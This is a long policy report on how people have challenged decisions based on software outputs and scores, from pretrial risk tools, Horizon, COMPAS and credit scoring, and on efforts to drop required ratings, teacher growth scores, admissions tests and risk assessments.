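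Judges can add unequal treatment of their own. In an earlier 2019 paper on Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in release. Stevenson, however, found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for trends that differed across the state. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded more to the law than judges in cities, so statewide averages could show a growing gap even if each judge treated black and white defendants alike.

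Scores can also look more precise than they are. The shoplifting defendant's 5 out of 6 means that people with his record were arrested more often than people with lower scores. It doesn't give his probability of being arrested again, so it shouldn't be read as five in six. He would drop a level when he turned 23. A judge who hears only "high risk" may imagine a much greater danger than the data support. A judge who knows the actual rate still has to decide how much risk justifies jail.

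Legislators have kept adjusting these requirements. In 2022 New Jersey changed its law so that a recommendation against release could count as sufficient initial evidence for detention, but only in cases with certain gun charges, according to a notice from New Jersey Courts. Kentucky still required judges to consider the score in January 2025, according to FindLaw. A 2026 bill in the Kentucky Legislature proposed removing that requirement while keeping the tool and requiring officials to test it regularly for accuracy across racial groups and genders. Under the bill, a low or moderate score would still count towards a defendant's release.

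## Challenging a decision that rests on a computer's output, 1999 to 2026

A New Jersey judge could correct Jonathan Mercedes's risk scores because the point system was public and the error came from a single fact. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of Britain's post offices, had much less to use in their defence when the Post Office prosecuted them over money that its accounting software showed as missing. English courts also presumed that the software was working, so a sub-postmaster who blamed it had to find evidence of a fault.

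### England drops its test for computer evidence

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once put the burden of proof on anyone who relied on a computer-produced document. They had to show that there was no good reason to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

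This rule was sometimes a formality. An expert witness, commenting on Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, recalled that it had many exceptions and that in one famous case a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for the computer. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

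That requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because the evidence needed usually belongs to the system's owner. The professional body BCS, quoted in Computer Weekly, said that defendants in cases like Horizon had struggled to obtain system logs and error reports, and that some lower courts lacked the expertise to examine them.

### The Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was the Post Office's accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible and often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people on figures that were false because of software faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had tried to obtain more of Horizon's records before the trial. The Court of Appeal quashed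 her conviction in 2021.

Even a very reliable system can produce weak evidence in the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches close their accounts every month, and the software wrongly shows a serious shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. That produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If staff steal from 12 other branches in the same year, half of the shortfalls that investigators examine are false. A court that asks only whether the computer usually works will miss this, because investigators examine only the accounts that show a shortfall.

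People who have followed the scandal disagree about how much the presumption mattered. The Post Office Scandal blog's author knew of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone had quoted it. An account in New Law Journal blames deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, accepted that there had been shocking failures of professional duty, but told the House of Lords that the presumption had made them easier (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

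The two explanations are compatible. A prosecutor who doesn't have to show that a system works has little reason to look for its faults, even if nobody mentions the presumption in court. But a new burden of proof would not by itself have stopped the Post Office from withholding what it knew.

### Where reform stands

Ministers have repeatedly opposed change on the same grounds. In April 2024 the government resisted an amendment to remove the presumption, arguing that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent and that a change could impede prosecutors. When the next attempt came that December, Labour was in power and the responsible minister had herself signed the April amendment. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed that amendment, later used the government's point to argue for change. If computer evidence is so pervasive, she asked in a speech reproduced by Parallel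 Parliament, "how can we allow it to remain above the law?"

The government asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed admitting computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that she withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Arbuthnot noted that this would leave the presumption in place. He also cited a letter in which the minister described stricter rules abroad: France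 requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a statutory procedure for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot said that criminal courts in those countries were still able to function.

In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, was more worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove that a computer worked in every case that uses its output (*Minutes*, 2026). It approved narrower amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. These amendments promote compliance with two existing sections of a 2003 act. One covers hearsay in business documents. The other requires proof that the information people fed into a machine was accurate, but it doesn't require proof that the machine processed that information correctly, and incorrect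 processing was the main problem with Horizon.

US Courts (2025) described a proposed rule that would require the party offering a machine's output as evidence to show that it is reliable. The rule would apply when no expert presents the output and it would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The judge could then admit it only if it met the reliability test for experts. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

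A system can also operate properly and still be wrong. An AI model that identifies the right face in nine cases out of ten is working as designed when it picks the wrong one in the tenth. Probable Futures, a research project based at Northumbria University, therefore told the British government that both the old section 69 and the presumption were out of date. A court needs to know such a model's error rate in cases like the one before it, and neither rule requires that evidence.

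### Secret formulas in Wisconsin and Houston

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS software rated him a high risk. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret, so although Loomis knew his scores, neither he nor the judge could see how much weight the software gave to each answer.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016 that Loomis had enough information to defend himself, because he could check his answers and the public records behind the scores and argue that the result was wrong. It required written warnings, including one about the secret formula, in any presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had said he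 would have imposed it without the scores. A defendant who checks the inputs can find a conviction that belongs to someone else, but not a coding error or a badly chosen weight. The warnings do not include an estimate of how far off a score might be.

A federal judge in Texas reached a different result in 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The district rated teachers with EVAAS, a system that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. SAS, the company behind it, kept the formulas and code secret even from the district. The district conceded that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. It had also told teachers that correcting a single score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

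The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the method was too irrational for a public employer to use. But he let them go to trial on the claim that the procedure was unfair, because they had no meaningful way to check that the scores threatening their jobs were correct. SAS did not have to reveal its secrets, and if keeping them made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was for the district to drop its policy. The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores if the teachers could not test them independently.

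The outcomes differed partly because the scores played different roles. The judge in Loomis could point to other reasons for the sentence, whereas a low EVAAS score could itself be the reason a teacher lost a job. The Houston ruling also decided less than its reputation suggests, because it came from one district court before trial, and the settlement bound only the parties.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes opacity caused by trade secrets from opacity caused by complexity. Loomis and the Houston teachers faced the first kind, which a court order or a purchasing contract could remove. Publishing a model with billions of parameters would help a defendant much less, because even experts would struggle to explain why it produced a given answer.

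### European judges look behind the lender

Credit scores raised another difficulty in Europe, because one company usually calculates the score and another refuses the customer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

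In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the data it used and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the lender decided whom to refuse.

If the EU's Court of Justice had accepted this, the woman could not have obtained an explanation of her score from either company. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its method because it had not made the decision, and the lender, which had, did not know the method. The court ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. This made SCHUFA subject to the GDPR's restrictions and disclosure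 duties for such decisions. The German court still had to determine whether national law provided a valid exception, and the ruling gave the woman no right to the loan.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer could not find out how Dun & Bradstreet had used the data, even after an Austrian court found its disclosure inadequate.

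The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The company might meet this duty by showing how much different data would have changed the result. The court also ruled that trade secrets are not automatically protected. A company that invokes them must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. In Loomis's case, by contrast, not even the sentencing judge had seen the formula.

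### When an official signs the decision

British courts need not follow these judgments, which date from after Brexit, and UK law has since diverged. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant, solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026. People must be able to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

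The safeguards do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. If software refuses a grant application without anyone looking at it, the applicant can use all four safeguards. But if an official reads the software's recommendation, considers the file and also refuses, the applicant has none of them under Article 22C, although the same software may have made the same mistake. The official could have noticed the mistake, but she may be reluctant to override the software if she would take the blame for doing so.

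Huq argues that an older duty in public law should fill the gap. It comes from *Tameside*, a 1970s case about a newly elected council that had decided to keep its grammar schools. The Secretary of State ordered the council to follow an earlier plan to abolish them, because he doubted that it could select pupils in time if teachers refused to help. He had not found out whether it could manage without the teachers. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, said that a decision-maker must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

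Applied to AI, the duty would cover the system as well as the applicant. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation would need sufficient grounds to believe that the system is suitable and reliable. How much she would have to find out would depend on the statute and how far she relies on the system. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson links the same case to local councils and warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where key data came from or how good they are.

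The duty leaves the authority mostly free to decide how much to investigate. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, a judge added that it is not enough to show that further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests more searching review when a system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

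Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt. If an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational. This would cover an agency that has never asked for test results. It is less clear that it would cover one that has read a thin validation report and declared itself satisfied, and Craig's approach would give the applicant a better chance against such an agency. Courts may already be asking for more in some fields. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry than people had thought when she detains certain migrants.

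### "Clear evidence" in Canada

It can be hard to prove what software did when an official's name is on the decision, as Canadian visa applicants have found. Immigration officers process applications with the help of Chinook, a program the government says is not AI. *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI*, an article from the Toronto law firm Torkin Manes, describes two failed challenges in the Federal Court.

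In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman refused a work permit argued that the officer had left the decision to the Chinook software. She pointed to the speed of the decision and the similar reasons the officer gave her relatives. The court replied that similar reasons were natural because the family had submitted the same supporting documents, and that her account of how Chinook worked was speculation. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), nothing showed that the officer had used Chinook. The court said that using Chinook does not make a decision unfair or unreasonable without "clear evidence".

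Some requirement of this kind makes sense. If using a program were enough to overturn a decision, every refused applicant could reopen a case by mentioning it, even when an officer had assessed the application carefully. But applicants see only the letter and the officer's notes. Torkin Manes expects that some will have to hire computer experts and question officials to meet the burden, which is a lot to ask of someone seeking a temporary visa. It would be cheaper for the government to record what the program showed the officer and produce it on request. The applicant would still have to show that it mattered.

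### An explanation is not yet a reason to reverse

A person who receives a full explanation may still have no grounds for getting the decision changed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that an institution revoke its decision. They distinguish it from recourse, which means advice on getting a better result next time. They also note that developers and institutions must show that a model is reliable overall, while the person affected has to find the error in her own case.

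Counterfactual explanations, the most common kind, are better suited to recourse than to challenging a decision. They describe a change that would have altered the result, such as "a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher". Software usually finds one by searching for a small change to the applicant's data. Suppose the lender's file wrongly contains three missed payments that belong to a stranger with the same name. The applicant is told that she needs a higher income, which is true of the model, but she isn't told about the payments. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice suggested showing how different data would have changed the result. That explanation could also leave her unaware of the error.

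Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. This applicant could ask what would have happened if she had never missed a payment. If the model would have approved the loan in that case, she would know to check her payment record.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) starts instead from the presumption that the decision may be wrong, and asks what evidence should persuade an institution to reverse it by its own standards. Suppose a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above 90%. The model gives an applicant 87%. Refusing her could be a mistake in two ways.

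She might be one of the 87 in every 100 such people who would have repaid. The refusal is then "normatively" incorrect, because it misses the lender's real aim even though the lender applied its threshold properly. Or the lender's data or model might be wrong, and her true facts might justify a 94% probability of repayment. The refusal is then "epistemically" incorrect, because it breaks the lender's own rule about how much risk to accept.

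What the applicant can show determines how strong her case is, as the table sets out with examples.

| What the applicant can show | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The model favours people who ask for larger loans, which makes no sense | There may be an error somewhere among similar cases, but not necessarily in hers |
| Equally well-supported models disagree about her | The lender's evidence does not settle her case |
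| Her file contains a false fact, and correcting it changes the result | The refusal does not follow from her true circumstances |
| The model ignored strong evidence that she will repay, such as a guaranteed income | The lender misjudged whether she would repay |

The last three rows are the grounds Freiesleben and colleagues give for reversing a decision. They say standard explanation methods cover only the first row, even when people combine them with common sense.

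Disagreement between models is the ground most open to dispute. In a large pool of applicants, equally good models will always disagree about some people near the threshold. A lender that approves everyone whom any of these models would accept has in effect lowered its threshold and will see more defaults. Having a person review those cases would take the disagreement into account without deciding them all the same way. A factual error is much simpler to act on, and Loomis could have found an error of that kind.

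Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, so they appeal to the institution's own principles. This gives little help to a person who objects to the principle itself. A student who thinks her school should tolerate more cheating to avoid false accusations is disputing the threshold, and evidence about her own exam can't settle that dispute.

### Recorded models and unrecorded judgement

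Huang and Grote report that some critics of a right to explanation think it can hold computers to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer who turns someone down may not know her own reasons, and may give respectable ones afterwards. Nobody can examine how she weighed the application, which was also true before lenders used scores.

A recorded model allows tests that are impossible with a loan officer, who cannot forget her first answers and decide 10,000 cases again. An auditor can rerun 10,000 old applications through the model with only the postcode changed and count how many results change. If 400 do, the auditor knows how much the postcode matters and can list the people it affected. The auditor may not need to understand the formula to run this test, so complexity is less of an obstacle to testing a model than to explaining it.

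This advantage depends on someone keeping the exact version of the model and the data it used, and letting an outsider run the test. Horizon kept logs and error reports, but sub-postmasters couldn't get access to them. Houston's scores came from a calculation that was repeatable in principle, but neither the district nor the teachers could repeat it. An audit of the model also covers only part of the decision when an official combines the model's recommendation with her own impressions.

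People must also know that there is a record to ask for. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that an AI system is affecting them. It warned that some will be harmed and unable to get redress, because the law is patchy and no single body co-ordinates the regulators.

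## Attempts to remove required ratings, tests and scores, 2010 to 2025

A person who wins a dispute over a score usually gets one decision corrected, while the institution keeps using the tool for everyone else. Ending the requirement would help everyone else too. Since 2010, American lawmakers, universities and agencies have tried to end requirements for credit ratings, teachers' test-based scores, admissions tests and risk scores. They often changed the rule, but people did not always stop using the tools.

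### Credit ratings after the financial crisis

Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. Most of their income comes from the companies whose bonds they grade. According to Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* (2018), a federal bank regulator became the first to write the ratings into a rule in 1936. Regulators wanted banks and funds to hold safe investments, and "investment grade" was a convenient way to define "safe". By 1997 more than 1,000 securities regulations mentioned officially recognised rating agencies, and rules on banking, real estate and pensions contained another 1,200 references.

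Before 2007 the credit rating agencies gave many mortgage-backed securities far higher ratings than they deserved. Members of both parties in Congress concluded that investors had neglected their own checks because the government required ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore ordered every federal agency to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" from its regulations and substitute a standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate. International regulators asked only for removal "wherever possible".

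Mollengarden compared the wording of rules at five agencies before and after the act.

| Regulator | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | A foreign bank holding customers' money needs $1 billion in capital or a high rating | Only the capital test remains |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Certain deposits need an investment-grade rating | The issuer needs "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" |
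| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions should consider rating agencies' reports | They should consider "external assessments of creditworthiness" |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Banks may not buy debt rated below investment grade | They may not buy debt below "investment quality" |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Certain short-term debt needs one of the top two ratings | Unchanged in 2017 |

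The Comptroller's office defines "adequate capacity" as a low risk of default and an expectation of full and timely repayment, which Mollengarden notes is close to a tautology. A bank could previously look up a rating in seconds, but now it has to judge for itself whether the risk is low. None of the five regulators tried to stop firms from consulting ratings, so a bank can still check the rating and then write its own reasons. For government debt, some banking regulators switched to another outside source, the country classifications of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD warns against comparing these classifications with credit ratings.

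The SEC had already considered removing ratings from its rule on money market funds, which hold short-term debt and aim to keep each share worth exactly $1. Since 1983 the rule had allowed a fund to buy only debt that its board considered very low risk and a rating agency had graded highly. Most people who responded to the SEC's 2008 proposal wanted to keep the ratings, and its own inspectors had found that funds varied worryingly in how well they checked their investments. The SEC kept the ratings in 2009. Congress overruled that decision in 2010, and the SEC did not finish a replacement until 2015.

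Another SEC rule, Regulation M, limits trading by firms that are helping to sell new securities, with exceptions for some safe bonds. Commissioner Peirce (2023) pointed out in *Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act* that the SEC removed ratings from those exceptions only in June 2023, almost thirteen years after the Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC replaced the ratings with another required analysis. Ordinary bonds now qualify if the issuer's probability of default is below a set threshold, according to the SEC's *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M*. Lizarraga (2023), another commissioner, explained that the new standard relies on credit risk models.

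### Why investors kept using ratings

Section 939A did not apply to private contracts. An investment fund's mandate sets out for investors what its managers may buy. In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022) searched bond fund mandates for references to ratings, including terms such as "investment grade" and "high yield". The share of funds that used ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020 in the United States, and from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021 in Europe.

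These references affect what funds buy. Investment-grade bonds made up 96% of the corporate bonds in funds with an investment-grade mandate, 7% in high-yield funds and 60% in funds whose mandates did not mention ratings. Managers who stray from a mandate can be sued. Schwab paid $119 million to settle investors' claims that one of its bond funds had departed from its investment policies.

Baghai and colleagues offer three explanations for the increase. Investors may still trust ratings of ordinary company and government bonds, because the worst losses in the crisis came from complex securities that most of these funds do not hold. Funds also compete for customers, and a limit based on ratings reassures people that the manager will not gamble with their money. Finally, ratings may persist as a convention even if a better measure exists, because they are most useful when everyone else uses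 them. This last explanation resembles Arthur's model of increasing returns. The study cannot show how much each explanation contributed.

The federal government also continued to use ratings outside its regulations. When the pandemic disrupted credit markets in 2020, the Federal Reserve set up emergency programmes to buy corporate bonds. The New York Fed's *FAQs* required the issuer to have been rated at least BBB- or its equivalent, the lowest investment grade, by a major agency on 22 March. The Fed also made loans secured on asset-backed securities, which are related to the mortgage securities the agencies had misjudged. It required these securities to have the highest rating from at least two agencies, according to a summary by the Structured Finance Association (2020). Many state laws still refer to ratings, because Dodd-Frank dealt only with federal rules.

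Mollengarden thinks Congress chose the wrong remedy. Congress believed investors relied on ratings too much, which implies that some reliance was reasonable, yet it ordered agencies to remove every reference to them. The act reduced the government's endorsement of a few companies' opinions, which was part of its purpose. But a fund manager who ignores ratings may still struggle to attract investors, so in much of the bond market a practical requirement replaced the written one. Moody's had told the SEC in 2003 that rating agencies could keep serving investors if regulators stopped using their ratings.

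### Teacher evaluation by test growth

Few outsiders needed teachers' scores the way investors needed bond ratings. Around 2010 many states began to evaluate teachers partly by "student growth", meaning how much their pupils' results had improved. The Houston scores that a federal judge criticised in 2017 used a version of this method.

Federal pressure explains much of the spread of teacher evaluations linked to pupils' achievement. The No Child Left Behind law required every pupil in the country to reach grade level in reading and mathematics by 2014, which was unrealistic. The Obama administration offered states relief from the law if they committed to using such evaluations (Education Week, 2017). Its Race to the Top programme offered further incentives.

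| Year | States requiring growth data |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 15 |
| 2015 | 43 |
| 2019 | 34 |
| About 2022 | 30 |

These counts come from the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a group that favours such data. The 2015 total consists of 42 states and the District of Columbia (Education Week, 2015). That year NCTQ said test-based evaluation had a "strong foothold" in state policy, but some observers doubted it would outlast the Obama administration.

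In December 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which ended the federal incentives for stricter teacher evaluation. By 2019, ten states and the District of Columbia had dropped the requirement to include student growth data in teacher evaluations, while Alabama and Texas had added it, according to THE Journal's *State Rules on Teacher Evals Reverting to Pre-ESSA Status Quo* (2019). NCTQ's *State of the States 2019* (2019) reported that momentum for stricter evaluation had "ground to a halt" without the incentives. Even so, NCTQ's *Do states require student growth data to be included in teacher evaluations?* still lists twice as many states with the requirement as in 2009.

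The number of state laws overstates how much the scores mattered. In January 2017 the National Council on Teacher Quality found 30 states where pupils' learning had to be at least a significant part of a teacher's evaluation. In 28 of them, a teacher who did badly on that part could still earn an overall rating of effective (Spaces4Learning, *Despite Reforms, Most States Allow Teachers to Earn Effective Ratings*, 2017). In 2015 New York raised the weight of test scores to as much as 50%, then suspended the use of state test scores later that year. Teachers there would still receive a growth score, but it would not affect their jobs (Education Week, 2016). Nevada kept student growth in its evaluations for the 2021–22 school year but gave it a weight of zero.

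Bond ratings had disappeared from many federal rules, but investors kept using them. New York and Nevada, by contrast, kept the calculation or the rule after teachers' growth scores had lost their effect. Schools could manage without growth scores because principals were already evaluating teachers by observing lessons, and they continued to do so. Some states also let school districts choose their own evidence. Alaska permits districts to use data on pupils' learning, and Kansas requires them to consider "student performance", which need not include an objective measure of growth.

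Teachers' unions had argued that factors outside a teacher's control affect test scores (Education Week, 2019). The unions have members in every state and a direct interest in the result, so they could keep up the pressure after Congress withdrew the incentives. NCTQ regards the decline as a loss for pupils, and said in 2022 that, according to research, such requirements could considerably improve learning. The figures show that states withdrew the requirement, but they don't measure the effect on the quality of teaching.

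### Universities drop the SAT

American universities had long required applicants to take the SAT or ACT, two national admissions tests. During the pandemic in 2020, many students could not take them, so hundreds of universities suspended the requirement. Most became "test-optional", letting applicants decide whether to submit a score. According to Fox News, the University of California (UC) became "test-blind" after a legal settlement, meaning its admissions staff do not consider scores at all.

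The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) restored its SAT/ACT requirement in March 2022. Its dean of admissions, Stuart Schmill, said that considering scores significantly improved students' success at MIT, particularly in mathematics, according to CBS News' *MIT Bringing Back SAT/ACT Test Requirement*. He told MIT News that the tests were most useful for finding well-prepared applicants from poorer backgrounds who had no access to advanced courses. Higher Ed Dive reports that Purdue University followed later that year.

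Dartmouth College's president and dean of admissions asked four professors to study applicants from 2017 to 2022, a period that included both test-required and test-optional admissions. Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues (2024), in *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores*, found that SAT scores alone explained about 22% of the variation in students' first-year grades. High school grades alone explained 9%, and the two together explained 25%. Adding SAT scores to high school grades therefore improved the prediction much more than adding high school grades to SAT scores.

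The test-optional policy had also hurt some of the applicants it was supposed to help. Dartmouth judges scores against those of other students at the applicant's school, so a 1400 from a student in a poor area can be impressive. Applicants saw only that most Dartmouth students had scored higher, and many with scores of 1400 or less did not submit them.

Some applicants sent Dartmouth their scores and then asked it to ignore them, so Cascio and colleagues could compare applicants who hid their scores with those who revealed them. Among less-advantaged applicants who scored between 1450 and 1490, Dartmouth admitted 2.0% of those who hid their scores and 7.4% of those who revealed them. More-advantaged applicants had about the same chance either way.

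Applicants who reveal a score may also be stronger in other ways, so the score may not account for the whole gap. Cascio and colleagues estimated that about 1,000 less-advantaged applicants a year withheld a score above 1400. This estimate assumes that the 19% of hidden scores Dartmouth later obtained were typical of the rest. Dartmouth also had first-year grades only for students it had admitted, much as courts can observe missed hearings only among defendants they have released.

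Test-optional policies can also discourage applicants by raising published averages. At Columbia University, 61% of students admitted in 2023 had submitted scores, with a median SAT of 1540, up from 1505 in 2019. Leton (2026), in *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*, attributes such increases at selective universities to applicants submitting only scores that help them. An applicant with a 1500 may then decide that it looks too low and withhold it, which pushes the median up again.

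Dartmouth restored its SAT/ACT requirement in February 2024. In June 2026 Columbia became the last of the eight Ivy League universities to do so, after a faculty review found scores a useful indicator of success. Notre Dame News' *Notre Dame to reinstate standardized testing requirement for fall 2028 applicants* announced another return that September. These universities are more selective than most, and a college that accepts most applicants has less need to rank them. At least 1,900 American colleges were test-optional when Dartmouth made its decision, according to Alfonseca (2024), in *Dartmouth reinstates SAT/ACT scores, drawing attention to role of standardized tests*.

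### California's unfinished test

The University of California has gone longest without scores among the universities described here, and its results are harder to interpret. In 2020 a UC task force recommended keeping the tests, fearing that without them more students would drop out and first-year grades would fall. Zinshteyn (2026) reports in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* that instead graduation rates rose slightly, more students returned for a second year, and average first-year grades have increased since 2021.

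About 3,000 current and former UC professors nevertheless signed open letters in 2026 asking UC to bring back tests, because they saw more students with weak mathematics and writing. UC has roughly 26,000 faculty, so the signatories are a minority, but they see students' work directly. Average grades might not show the problem if professors mark more leniently or students choose easier courses.

Two economists presented opposing evidence to UC's governing board in November 2026 (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity*, 2026). Jesse Rothstein of UC Berkeley said that the share of admitted students from underrepresented minorities rose between 2019 and 2025, from 22% to 26% at UCLA and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley. He argued that the SAT predicts success by measuring students' backgrounds, which a university would not want to use directly. John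 Friedman of Brown University replied that unequal schooling causes the gaps in scores, and that students with good grades but low scores are more likely to struggle at university.

At Dartmouth, SAT scores explained between 14% and 21% of the variation in first-year grades within the more- and less-advantaged groups. If the SAT merely measured background, it should predict little among students from similar backgrounds, so this result supports Friedman. However, the groups are broad, and Dartmouth is very different from a large public university. Rothstein's objection also concerns fairness, since a score can predict grades well and still exclude students because their schools taught them badly.

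The University of California (UC) will not change its policy before June 2027, according to its *Undergraduate admissions policies*. One alternative to the SAT is the Smarter Balanced test, which all California public school students already take in 11th grade. Rothstein said it might predict success about as well as other standardised tests. Adopting it would bring a test back into UC admissions without restoring the SAT.

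### Risk scores lose an advocate

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore organisation that campaigns to reduce the number of unconvicted people in jail, had long urged courts to use risk scores. It believed the data would show judges how rarely released defendants cause trouble. In February 2020 it reversed its position. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) argues that the tools draw on data shaped by structural racism and therefore deepen inequality. Some places that adopted the institute's programme had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups.

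The Pretrial Justice Institute proposed that police issue more citations instead of making arrests, that courts hold full detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, and that local services help defendants with problems such as transport to court. In *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), it added that the tools can't accurately predict who will flee or commit a violent crime. Other researchers defended the tools in an open letter. The institute could withdraw its support but could not change the law, and judges in New Jersey and Kentucky still had to consider the scores.

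Californians voted on a similar requirement that November. A 2018 state law would have abolished money bail and had courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release. Bail companies, which would have lost their business, gathered enough signatures to suspend the law and force a referendum, Proposition 25. Some civil rights groups also opposed the law because they feared risk scores would keep people in jail unfairly. About 56% of voters rejected the law.

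The bail industry also campaigned against the tools. An article in Law360 accused the head of the American Bail Coalition of misleading readers by calling the tools secretive, and pointed out that the most widely used ones had been public for years. It added that money bail is itself among the most racially biased ways to decide who goes free.

In the referendum, opponents of risk scores stopped a statewide requirement to use them before it took effect, but reformers who wanted to end money bail lost. California's judges kept money bail, and in 2021 the state's Supreme Court ordered them to consider what a defendant could afford. Courts in some counties continued to use risk scores, which the referendum had not banned.

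From 2018, staff at Oregon's child-abuse hotline could consult an algorithm that estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care or face another investigation. The state's Department of Human Services stopped using it at the end of June 2022, soon after journalists reported concerns about racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Hotline staff moved to Structured Decision Making, a formal method that guides their decisions with standard questions instead of a statistical prediction.

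### Which removals lasted

The table compares these attempts by four conditions that might have affected the outcome.

| Tool | Source of the requirement | Available substitute | Outsiders who depended on it | Organised opposition to it | Use that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Federal regulations | Vague definitions, models | Investors, fund managers | Members of both parties in Congress | Almost all US bond funds |
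| Teachers' growth scores | State laws under federal pressure | Lesson observations | Few | Teachers' unions | About 30 states, some with little effect |
| SAT and ACT | University policy | Grades, recommendations | Few | Strongest at UC, which settled a lawsuit | Required again at many selective universities |
| California's bail scores | State law that never took effect | Money bail | Few | Bail industry, some civil rights groups | Some counties |
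| Oregon's child-welfare score | Agency policy | Structured questions | Few | Little | None at the hotline |

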